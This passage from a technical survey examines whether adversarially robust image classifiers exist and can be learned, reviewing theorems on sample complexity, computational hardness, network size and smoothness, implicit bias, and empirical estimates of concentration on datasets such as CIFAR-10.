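It is debatable whether these people made mistakes. If nine viewers in ten see a different animal, the picture may have become a picture of that animal. People have adversarial examples at this budget under the corrupted-instance definition, but not if human judgement decides the true label of the altered picture. Either way, a classifier that agrees with people cannot keep its original answers on such images, so human vision does not show that robust classifiers exist at an ℓ2 budget of 30.

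Even the usual CIFAR budget of 8/255 may sometimes be large enough to change an image's true class. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes changes within that budget to a small picture of a house, after which both the model and human viewers called it a road. The note defends the attacked model and presents its measurements as preliminary, but if such pairs are real, these classes are closer together than the measured gaps suggest.

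People do much better than networks on some larger changes to images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covered images with semi-transparent geometric patterns. At one of the heavier settings, even the best models misclassified about 13 per cent of the images that people recognised. Two other studies tested whether people respond to adversarial images as machines do. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often predict the machine's label. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement was weak, and that it fell to near chance after the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers. Neither study measures how robust people are, because predicting a machine's error is different from making it.

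Nobody can compute the gradient of a human brain, so all of these tests use attacks designed against networks, and Gaziv and colleagues showed how much the choice of attack matters. People are clearly more robust than ordinary networks to the changes that fool those networks. It is unknown whether they would withstand a direct attack at the usual perturbation sizes.

### From existence to a classifier that someone can build

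The classifier in the theorem of Yang and colleagues needs the distance from an input to every possible cat image, and anyone who could compute that would already have solved the classification problem. The obvious substitute is to store the training images and give each new input the label of the nearest one. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves that a two-layer network with one hidden unit per stored image can implement this rule, with 100 per cent robust accuracy on the stored images for any budget up to half the gap. This guarantee does not cover new images, and *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) reports that a nearest-neighbour classifier labelled only 78.85 per cent of Restricted ImageNet test images correctly, even without an attacker.

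Ordinary network designs can also represent robust classifiers, at least for the images in a benchmark. Yang and colleagues trained networks on the test images, which a real evaluation would not allow. The CIFAR-10 network reached 100 per cent standard accuracy and 99.99 per cent robust accuracy on those images, against a ten-step attack with a budget of 0.031. So the size and design of the network did not prevent robustness. It remained unclear whether training on other images would produce such a network.

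To find out, they compared training methods and measured the steepness of each network, meaning the largest change in its output per unit of input change within the budget, averaged over test images. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results:

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
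| Penalty on large gradients | 80.7% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 93.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 91.2% | 13 |

The most robust networks were the least steep, as one would expect from the theorem, but being less steep did not guarantee robustness. On MNIST, raising 1/λ from 3 to 6 made a small network less than half as steep but reduced its robust accuracy from 96.7 to 93.7 per cent.

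The larger problem, shown in the two middle columns, is that adversarial training produced a network that withstood the attack on 93.5 per cent of its training images but on less than half of new ones. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.6 to 52.3 per cent and left standard accuracy about the same. On SVHN, robust accuracy rose from 58.1 to 63.2 per cent and standard accuracy from 91.8 to 93.5 per cent. Dropout did not help adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy fell from 43.5 to 43.1 per cent.

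They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the images. Their results show that these methods fall well short of what the theorem allows, but better methods may not be enough to close the gap. Pal and colleagues point out that the regions containing the cat and dog images may be so complex that finding a classifier to separate them robustly is computationally hard. More data may also be necessary. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) describes a task in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning the robust one takes an exponential amount of data.

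## The case that robust classifiers are hard to learn

A robust classifier can exist even if nobody is able to find it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much training data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Other theorists have suggested that networks are too small, or that ordinary training tends to produce fragile networks rather than robust ones.

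### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a task in which a single training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier but not a robust one. The two classes are round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred on θ and −θ. The learner knows this but does not know θ. θ has length √d, so its typical coordinate is about 1 in size, while the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of up to the order of d^(1/4).

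The learner can estimate θ by averaging its training examples, after reversing the sign of those from the negative class. It then labels a new input by whether the input points the same way as the estimate. Suppose d is 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 6. The attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.5, a twelfth of its standard deviation. The formula for linear classifiers then gives roughly these accuracies:

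| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 20% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

With one example, the estimate of θ is mostly noise. The noise hardly affects standard accuracy, because its direction is random and almost perpendicular to new inputs. But the noise is still part of the classifier's weights, and an attacker can exploit it by shifting every coordinate against its weight. A classifier that used the true θ would be almost perfectly robust here, so the lack of robustness comes only from having too little data.

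Schmidt and colleagues proved that when the ℓ∞ budget ε is small, this averaging method needs at most on the order of ε²√d examples. They also proved that no method can do much better. If σ is on the order of d^(1/4) and the learner has fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, its expected robust accuracy is barely above the one half that a classifier gets by always giving the same answer. With a hundred times as many dimensions, a learner needs about ten times as many examples for robustness but still only one for accuracy.

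The proof of the lower limit works by comparing what the learner knows with what the attacker can erase.

1. Before any training, θ could be anywhere, with each coordinate following a bell curve of standard deviation 1.
2. After n examples, the learner has a best guess z for θ. As far as the learner can tell, new positive inputs form a Gaussian cloud around z, and new negative inputs form an identical cloud around −z.
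3. If every coordinate of z is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract z from each positive input and add it to each negative one. Both clouds are then centred on zero, and nothing the learner knows can separate them.
4. A typical coordinate of z has size √(n/(σ² + n)), which is small until n is comparable with σ², and σ² is of the order of √d.

The attacker uses one fixed change for each class, and these changes work against every learning method. This gives another explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which is that the networks have all learned from too little data.

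The amount of data needed for robustness depends on the data's distribution as well as its dimension. In a second task, Schmidt and colleagues made every coordinate either 1 or −1, with one value slightly more likely depending on the class. One example is again enough for accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. But a classifier can first round each coordinate to 1 or −1, which undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is then enough for robustness too. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training examples a network needed for robust accuracy. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

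Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on random portions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The networks needed far more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. These results fit the theorem, but they come from adversarial training of particular networks, and a better method might need fewer images.

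### How much data robustness needs in general

Theorists can also ask how many examples are enough for any data distribution. Learning theory usually fixes a set of permitted classifiers, called a class, and measures its richness by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a class with VC dimension v needs about v/e examples to reach an error rate of e, provided some classifier in the class makes no errors. The learner can pick any classifier in the class that fits the training data.

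Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) showed in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this recipe can fail for robust learning, using a class of VC dimension 1. Their construction starts with 3m inputs, far enough apart that an attacker cannot alter two of them into the same input. Every classifier in the class labels all 3m inputs positive but labels some altered versions of m of them negative, and no two classifiers label the same altered input negative. The real data are all positive and come from 2m of the inputs, chosen so that some classifier in the class also labels every altered version of them positive.

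A learner that sees m examples can rule out the classifiers with flaws next to those examples. It must still choose a classifier with m flaws somewhere among the inputs it has not seen, and it cannot tell which of those inputs will never occur. Montasser and colleagues extended the construction so that no amount of data is enough for every task the class allows. The difficulty arises because the learner must choose from the class, which does not include the perfectly robust classifier that labels everything positive.

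They also proved that a learner free to go outside the list can learn any class of finite VC dimension robustly, but their method could need a number of examples exponential in v. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently removed this exponential dependence with bagging, an old technique that trains many classifiers on random parts of the data and lets them vote. Different classifiers tend to have flaws in different places, so the majority rarely misclassifies an altered input that one of them gets wrong.

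Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof uses a counting argument. They assume the class has a classifier that is robust on all m training examples. For every subset of the examples, they train one classifier that is robust on that subset.

1. Leave out one example and take a vote among the classifiers trained without it. If an attacker can alter the example so that the vote is wrong, at least half of those classifiers are wrong on the altered version. Every classifier trained with the example is right on it.
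2. Let q be the number of examples that the attacker can beat in this way. When a classifier is wrong on one of these q altered inputs, the error reveals that the matching example was missing from its training subset.
3. A pattern of r errors therefore fixes r examples as missing, so at most 2^(m−r) of the 2^m subsets can produce it.
4. At least a sixteenth of all subsets produce a pattern with q/5 errors or more. But a class of VC dimension v can produce only about (2.72q/v)^v different patterns on q inputs.
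5. These few patterns can account for that many subsets only if q is at most 60v.

So the robust error on a new input is at most about 60v/m on average. With v = 10 and m = 60,000 examples, this bound is 1 per cent. Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that, in the worst case, robust learning needs the same number of examples as ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, whatever the attacker's perturbation set. They prove the matching result for classes in which no classifier is perfect.

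Hanneke and Shaeiri point out that their result does not contradict Schmidt and colleagues, because it compares the hardest data for ordinary learning with the hardest data for robust learning. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, so both kinds of learning may need about d examples in the worst case. Two Gaussian clouds are unusually easy for ordinary learning, which needs only one example, but robust learning benefits less. Photographs may be similar. The general bound is also vacuous for modern image networks, because their VC dimension is typically in the millions and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

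Bagging reduces the data needed for robust learning but adds computation. Montasser's method calls a robust training procedure about v* times, where v* is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. For linear classifiers v* is close to v, but for some classes it is 2^(v+1) − 1. He proved that for such classes a learner making fewer than v* calls can fail however much data it has. The proof assumes that each call finds a classifier with the fewest possible robust errors on its training data, which adversarial training only approximates.

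### How far apart the classes are

The Gaussian clouds overlap, whereas Yang and colleagues found gaps between image classes. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, therefore studied tasks in which some linear classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. They found that the number of examples needed to learn a robust classifier depends on how much space remains between the classes after the attacker perturbs the inputs.

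If the classes are only just far enough apart for the perturbation budget, the robust error after n examples in d dimensions can be as high as order d/n for any learning method, while the ordinary error is of order 1/n. An accurate boundary can lie anywhere in the gap between the classes, but a robust one has to lie almost exactly in the middle, which the learner can locate only by seeing enough examples near the edges of the gap.

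If the distance from each class to the boundary exceeds the perturbation budget by γ, a suitable learning method has a robust error of at most order Δ²/(γ²n), where Δ is the greatest distance between two inputs and n is the number of training examples. The number of dimensions does not appear in this bound.

Half the gap that Yang and colleagues measured between classes in CIFAR-10 is more than three times the usual perturbation budget. This doesn't establish that CIFAR-10 is the easier case, because the result covers only linear classifiers and some close relatives, and no linear classifier comes close to separating CIFAR-10's photographs of cats and dogs.

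### Enough data but too much computation

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn doubted that a lack of data is the main obstacle. They proved that if a robust classifier exists, the number of examples needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The chance that a bad candidate makes no robust error falls exponentially as examples are added, so doubling the number of candidates requires only a few more examples. The family of Gaussian tasks that Schmidt and colleagues used has about 2^d candidates, so about d examples are enough. Prach and Lampert's task needs exponentially many examples, so it would have to have far more candidates.

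But the learner may have to check every candidate. To show that this can be unavoidable, Bubeck and colleagues built a task around a few hidden directions. In all other directions, both classes follow the same bell curve. In the hidden directions, one class clusters around certain values and the other around values in between. They chose these values so that each class's average, its average square, and its averages of many higher powers match those of a bell curve.

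Someone who knows the hidden directions can tell the classes apart, even after moderate changes to the inputs. But to a learner that relies on averages, the data look like a bell curve along every direction except those very close to the hidden ones. The theorem shows that any statistical query algorithm, which sees only averages over the data and not individual examples, needs exponentially many queries. Bubeck and colleagues note that most known learning methods are of this kind, including the gradient methods that train neural networks.

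They then added one coordinate that reveals the label: it is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. An ordinary learner finds this coordinate immediately and classifies every example correctly. An attacker with a budget above ρ can erase the difference, and the classifier then has to solve the hard problem. Much as in the feature argument, the learner relies on a pattern that is easy to find but fragile instead of a robust one that is hard to find.

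Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, used a cryptographic construction instead of hidden directions. One class is random strings of bits, and the other is the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random to any fast algorithm. Their generator has a secret key, the two prime factors of a large number, and anyone with the key can recognise its output. A classifier with the key built in is therefore accurate, but an algorithm that could learn such a classifier from examples would break a standard cryptographic assumption. As before, adding a bit that reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy.

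They also claimed that the classifier with the key tolerates very large changes, but Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) found in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* that the key works only on undamaged output. A fast classifier therefore has to try every way of repairing a damaged string. For a string of 1,000 bits, there are about 170 million ways to change up to three bits, which is manageable, but more than 10²³ ways to change ten. A computer with unlimited time could still recognise a badly damaged output, because the generator's outputs are so sparse among all strings.

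Degwekar and colleagues repaired the construction with an error-correcting code, which lets a reader recover a message after some of its bits change. In their version, there is a fast classifier that tolerates changes to one-eighth of the bits, but no fast learner can find a classifier that does better than chance under attack. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and almost all cryptography requires them. They also built tasks in which robust classifiers exist but are all too slow to run.

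### Whether natural tasks are like this

Degwekar and colleagues proved that any task with a fast robust classifier that no fast learner can find would yield a one-way function and, under some further conditions, a weak form of public-key cryptography. They write that it would be very surprising if classifying images gave rise to cryptography, so if a robust classifier exists for a natural task, it can probably be found efficiently.

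Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn acknowledge that their proof needs a strong kind of hardness, in which a single fast attacker defeats every classifier that any fast learner produces, leaving each one no better than chance. Robust image classification could be hard in a weaker way, for instance if learners could reach 70 per cent robust accuracy but not 95, or if each learner needed its own attacker. The theorem gives no reason to rule that out. They regard hardness for natural data as the most important open question for their thesis, and say it is difficult even to state because nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images is.

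In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) give an encouraging result for a well-understood kind of data, inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution, with labels that may be unreliable. They compare their learner with the best classifier whose decision boundary has few inputs near it, meaning that for every distance r, at most a share Kr of inputs lie within r of the boundary. For a flat boundary through the centre, K is about 0.8. An earlier method for learning such classifiers could return an accurate classifier with a large share of inputs right next to its boundary.

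Their method fits a polynomial to the labels while limiting how much its value can change within distance r of a typical input. Finding the largest change exactly is too hard in general. They therefore add one extra variable that stands for distance, and require the polynomial to rise at least as fast in that variable as it does in any direction of the input. This gives an upper limit on the change that a computer can check quickly. The result is a classifier whose error is within e of the best and which has at most the order of Kr of inputs within r of its boundary. If Kr is no larger than about e, the running time is roughly

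d^(K²/e²)

ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. That is about the time that the best methods need without robustness.

Here robust learning takes almost no more computation than ordinary learning, but ordinary learning already takes a lot. For K = 1 and e = 0.1, the exponent is on the order of 100, which no computer could handle. The guarantee also covers only small perturbation budgets, with r up to about 1/K, while a typical input has length √d, as concentration of measure would lead one to expect. The theorem doesn't cover the hard tasks of Bubeck and colleagues, because their inputs only resemble a Gaussian distribution.

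### How many parameters a smooth network needs

Even with enough data and computation, a network may be too small to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered networks that fit noisy training labels so closely that they memorise some of the noise. Networks can do this with about as many parameters as training examples, but they need far more to do it smoothly, so that the output changes slowly as the input moves.

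An informal version of the argument combines concentration of measure with counting. Let n be the number of examples, d the dimension, p the number of parameters, and L the network's maximum steepness. We scale the inputs as if they lay on a sphere of radius 1.

1. On a high-dimensional sphere, a function with steepness L is nearly constant. At most points it is within about L/√d of its average.
2. Such a function can hardly follow random ups and downs in the labels. For one function chosen in advance, the chance of matching the noise in n examples to a fixed degree is about exp(−nd/L²), leaving out constants.
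3. A network with p parameters can represent about exp(p) noticeably different functions, leaving out logarithmic factors.
4. One of them is likely to fit the noise only if there are enough functions to make up for the small chance, which requires p to be at least about nd/L².

Rearranged, the law is

L ≥ √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. A network with just enough parameters to memorise its data, p ≈ n, has a steepness of at least about √d. A steepness of about 1 needs p ≈ nd.

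For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 times 3,072, or about 154 million. By this formula, a network with 50,000 parameters that memorised noisy labels would have a steepness of at least about 55. With 1.5 million parameters the minimum is about 10, and the steepness could fall to 1 only with about 154 million parameters.

These numbers are rough, because photographs do not fill all 3,072 dimensions. If they varied in only 100 independent ways, 5 million parameters would be enough. The law sets only a minimum size, so a larger network is not guaranteed to be smooth. It concerns the steepest point anywhere, while robust accuracy requires only that a network change slowly near real inputs. It also does not apply to a network that does not fit the noise in the labels. Its most useful lesson for designers may be that a network large enough for perfect training accuracy can be much too small for robustness.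 Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that bagging may help for a related reason, since many classifiers voting together act somewhat like one larger model, but they do not prove that the two are equivalent.

### Random networks are fragile from the start

Before training, designers set a network's weights at random, and theorists have shown that such networks have adversarial examples near almost any input. The simplest case is a single layer that outputs the sign of w · x, where w is a random vector. The direction of w is almost perpendicular to x, so w · x is only about 1/√d of the largest value it could have. The distance from x to the decision boundary is therefore about

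‖x‖ / √d

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 2 per cent of its length.

Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that random networks with several fully connected ReLU layers are about as fragile as single-layer ones, as long as each layer is narrower than the one before. Later theorists removed the condition on width. Daniely (2025) showed that adversarial examples also exist for convolutional networks, but at a larger distance than in the fully connected case, and did not give a way of finding them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* shows that, for many convolutional networks, one step along the gradient changes the label with at least 95 per cent probability, and that the step is about as short as in the single-layer case.

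The proof first shows that the network's output on a given input has magnitude at most a constant a, because positive and negative random terms mostly cancel. It then shows that the gradient there has length at least another constant C, and that the gradient hardly changes within a distance 2a/C of the input, so the network is nearly linear in that region. Moving that far along the gradient therefore changes the output by more than a, which is enough to reverse its sign. The distance 2a/C stays the same as images get larger, while the length of a typical image grows as the square root of the number of its values. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers that do not widen much, and smooth units in place of ReLU.

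A random network has learned nothing about images, so its adversarial examples only change a meaningless output. Part of the argument still applies after training if the weights stay very close to their starting values, as they can in extremely wide networks. *Adversarial Robustness Is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) proved that such networks can learn to classify well and still be vulnerable to a single gradient step on the input.

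The argument fails once training changes the weights substantially, because the output may then no longer be small or the gradient large. Adversarial training changes the weights this much and produces much more robust networks. So the theorems explain why networks normally start out fragile, but they do not show that trained networks must remain so.

### Which network ordinary training finds

Many networks fit the same training data, and the training method determines which one results. Earlier theorists had shown that gradient training, if it continues long after the network has stopped making errors, tends towards networks that separate the training data with small weights. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proved that this preference can lead to a fragile network even when a robust one exists.

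A toy case shows why small weights and fragility go together. Take 100 training inputs in 10,000 dimensions, each of length 100 and all perpendicular to one another, with 50 in each class. Two networks with one layer of ReLU units both label all of them correctly:

- The two-unit network has one unit that adds up how much an input overlaps with all the positive training inputs, and another that does the same for the negative ones. The output is the difference.
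- The hundred-unit network has one unit for each training input. A unit switches on only if the overlap with its own training input is more than half of what a perfect match would give.

An attacker can fool the two-unit network on every training input with a change of length just over 10. The change moves the input slightly away from all 50 training inputs of its own class and slightly towards all 50 of the other. These small effects add up, as they do with the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues. The hundred-unit network withstands any change shorter than 50, because a small overlap with many inputs does not activate any of its units.

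The two-unit network has much smaller weights than the robust one. Multiplying the size of each unit's incoming weights and threshold by its outgoing weight, then summing over the units, gives about 0.14 for the two-unit network and 100 for the robust one. Most of the robust network's total comes from the thresholds that make it robust.

Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient training makes two-layer networks vulnerable to small input changes whenever the training inputs are nearly perpendicular. With m training inputs of dimension d, a change of the order of √(d/m) is enough to fool the trained network, while some other network of the same type withstands changes of the order of √d. Adding training inputs therefore makes the trained network more fragile, as long as they stay nearly perpendicular. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended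 the result to clustered inputs. In that setting the trained network also classifies new inputs accurately, so ordinary testing would not reveal the flaw.

Photographs are far from perpendicular to one another, since most share broad areas of light and dark, and CIFAR-10 has many more training images than dimensions. The theorems also cover only two-layer networks. Most importantly, they describe ordinary training, so they do not apply to networks trained adversarially.

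## Whether real images meet the geometric assumptions

Photographs have thousands of dimensions, but high dimension alone does not satisfy the conditions of the geometric theorems. The cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues is useful only if a class's peak density U is low, and the theorem in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* is useful only if the inputs form a concentrated space. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so researchers have had to test these conditions indirectly.

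### Bigger digits are no harder to defend

Shafahi and colleagues first raised the dimension of MNIST digits without changing anything else, by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, a digit has 3,136 dimensions instead of 784. They proved that the limit on robustness stays the same if the perturbation budget is also multiplied by b. Every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable on at least a share p of a class with an ℓ2 budget of ε if and only if every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable on at least the same share with a budget of bε.

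The proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other.

- Any classifier of large digits can also handle small ones if the designer enlarges them first. Enlarging repeats each pixel b² times, so a change of length ε becomes a change of length bε. If the small-digit classifier is vulnerable at ε, the large-digit classifier inside it is vulnerable at bε.
- Any classifier of small digits can handle large ones if the designer first averages each block back into one pixel. Averaging cuts a change of length bε to a length of at most ε. If the large-digit classifier is vulnerable at bε, the small-digit classifier inside it is vulnerable at ε.

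The enlarged digit is also b times as long, so a perturbation of length bε changes each pixel by the same amount as one of length ε did before. In the cube theorem, U rises just fast enough to cancel the benefit the attacker would otherwise get from the extra dimensions.

Networks given ordinary training did not follow this rule, and those for enlarged digits were far easier to fool than those for the originals. The digits cannot be the cause, so Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the training. After adversarial training, the budget needed to fool the networks doubled each time the digits doubled in width, as the theorem predicts for the best classifier. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks were close to the limit, but the pattern is weak evidence for that, because a network could follow it while staying well short of the limit at every size.

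Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of dimensions (3,072) and also come in ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Dimension alone cannot explain this difference, and the researchers conclude that image complexity matters more. Neighbouring pixels match less closely in photographs than in digits, so photographs should be more spread out and have a lower U. But the researchers did not measure U for either dataset, and photographs may just be harder to learn from.

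### Estimating concentration from a sample

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar and colleagues tried to estimate concentration. They wanted to find the lowest robust error possible for any classifier with a standard error of at least α. Under the error-region definition, robust error is the share of images within ε of the error region. So they looked for a region that contains a share α of the images and gains as few others as possible when it expands by ε in every direction.

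They had only a sample of images and could not try every possible region, so they counted images in the sample and searched among simple shapes: balls for ℓ2 changes, and everything outside a set of boxes for ℓ∞ changes. The ℓ∞ search assumes that images form clusters, and that an error region next to a dense cluster will cover the cluster as soon as the region grows. It has four steps.

1. Rank the training images by how close their neighbours are, and keep the most crowded ones.
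2. Sort these into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as an error, and adjust how many images to keep until the errors make up a share α.
4. Extend the error region by ε and count how many test images it now contains.

Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the numbers of boxes and images grow together. With a fixed set of images, using too many boxes overfits the training images, and the result no longer holds for new ones. Error regions defined by a neural network also overfit.

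They compared their estimates with some of the most robust models of the time.

| Images and budget | Standard error of the region found | Robust error of the region found | Standard error of the model | Robust error of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.4% | 8.3% | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.2% | 29.2% | 12.7% | 53.0% |

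For MNIST with the ℓ∞ budget, the model's robust error was close to the estimate. On CIFAR-10, its robust error was 40 points above its standard error, and concentration could account for about 15 of those points. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the only reason image classifiers are vulnerable, and that the impossibility theorems should not discourage designers.

Concentration may account for even less than the table suggests. Mahloujifar and colleagues describe their figures as estimated lower bounds on the robust error of existing classifiers, but this is right only if their search found the region that grows most slowly. A later search found one that grows much more slowly. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, report a search over half-spaces for CIFAR-10 at the same ℓ∞ budget. The result implies that a classifier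 with a standard error of about 8 per cent could have robust accuracy as high as 90 per cent. The best model they knew of had about the same standard error and 66 per cent robust accuracy.

### Errors on the images that confuse people

Zhang and Evans doubted that 90 per cent was a realistic goal, because the estimate does not use labels. Shuffling all the labels in CIFAR-10 would leave the estimated concentration unchanged but make the task impossible to learn.

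They illustrated the problem with two round Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The slowest-growing error region of a given size is a half-space at the end of one cloud farthest from the other class. No sensible learning method would produce a classifier with this error region, because it would be right about the confusing inputs between the clouds and wrong about the inputs that are easiest to classify.

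So they required the errors to fall on images whose labels are uncertain. They used CIFAR-10H, a collection of labels that many people gave to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any other label)

If 90 per cent of people call an image a cat, 10 per cent call it a dog and the official label is "cat", its label uncertainty is 0.2. An even split gives 1, and an image that everyone gives the same wrong label, judged against the official one, gets 2. More than 80 per cent of the test images score below 0.1. The images that the leading robust models misclassified averaged between 0.17 and 0.23, so these models tend to fail on images that people find ambiguous.

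Zhang and Evans repeated the search for a slow-growing region, but accepted only regions with an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. This lowered the limit on robust accuracy from 90 to 82 per cent for a classifier with 8 per cent standard error. The best model's robust error was 26 points above its standard error. Concentration alone could explain about 2 of those points, and concentration together with ambiguous labels about 10.

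This limit depends on the threshold of 0.17, which Zhang and Evans took from existing models. It therefore applies only to classifiers whose mistakes are at least as ambiguous as those models' mistakes, and others could exceed it. Zhang and Evans used only half of the 10,000 images in the search and kept the rest for testing.

They suggest that a classifier should decline to classify the most ambiguous images. When a robust model skipped the most ambiguous 2 per cent, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5 to 60.4 per cent. Skipping 2 per cent of images could have raised it to at most 60.7 per cent, so most of the skipped images were already vulnerable to attack. But about 40 per cent of the remaining images were also vulnerable, and most of those had fairly clear labels.

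### How little of the cube a class fills

Neither of these estimates gives a value for U, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues calculated one for three datasets of larger images. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seeds, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 images made by ten image generators, and the classifier has to identify which generator made each image.

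For each class, they found the main directions in which its images vary, then measured the smallest box along those directions that contains all the images. They summarised its volume as a rate:

λ = −ln(volume) / n

At a rate of 0.80, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths is e^(−0.80), or about 0.45, compared with 1 for the whole cube. At any fixed rate above zero, the volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension rises, and here the rate also rose.

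| Images in the box | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all classes | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, all classes | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

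A class that fits inside such a box has a U of at least exp(λn). Let γ be the mean squared change per pixel value, so that ε² = nγ. With the smallest possible U, the cube theorem gives the probability that a random member of the class is misclassified or vulnerable as at least

1 − exp(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ))

For images of this size, the bound is positive only if πγ is about as large as λ or larger. For the average VegSeed class at 32 by 32 pixels, that means

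γ ≥ 0.80 / π ≈ 0.25

A mean squared change of 0.25 is a change of 0.5 to every pixel value, which is enough to turn every image the same grey. At 96 by 96 pixels, γ has to reach 0.93, which is close to swapping black and white in every pixel. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks typically need a γ of only 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, and even 10⁻⁴ is a change of 2.5 brightness steps per value. With γ at 10⁻⁴, the bound for the 32-by-32 images is a negative number with more than a thousand digits. The bound would be positive only if the class filled at least a ninth of the cube.

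A vacuous bound does not show that the images are safe, either. The small volumes fit the localisation that Pal and colleagues require, but their existence theorem also needs separated classes, and U does not measure where the other classes are. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider separation generally too hard to measure for real images. Their figures suggest that most of the localisation comes from what the images share across classes, such as smooth areas of colour. At 96 by 96 pixels, the rate is 2.31 for all VegSeed images together and 2.91 for a single class.

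Localisation defeats the cube theorem because that theorem depends on U, but the claim by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues that it breaks the assumptions of the concentration-based theorems in general is too broad. The theorem in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* does not include U. If every image were squeezed into a tiny corner of the cube, U would be enormous, but every image would also be closer to every error. Direct estimates of concentration for CIFAR-10 are therefore better evidence about that theorem than the volume of a class.

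The volume measurements are rough. A box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions. A 96-by-96 colour image has 27,648 dimensions, but VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe this as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class, and it could bias the result in several ways.

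- A box includes corners where no images of the class lie, so it can overstate the volume.
- Altered copies of 300 photographs miss most of the variety in a class. A new photograph might fall outside the box, so the box can also be too small.
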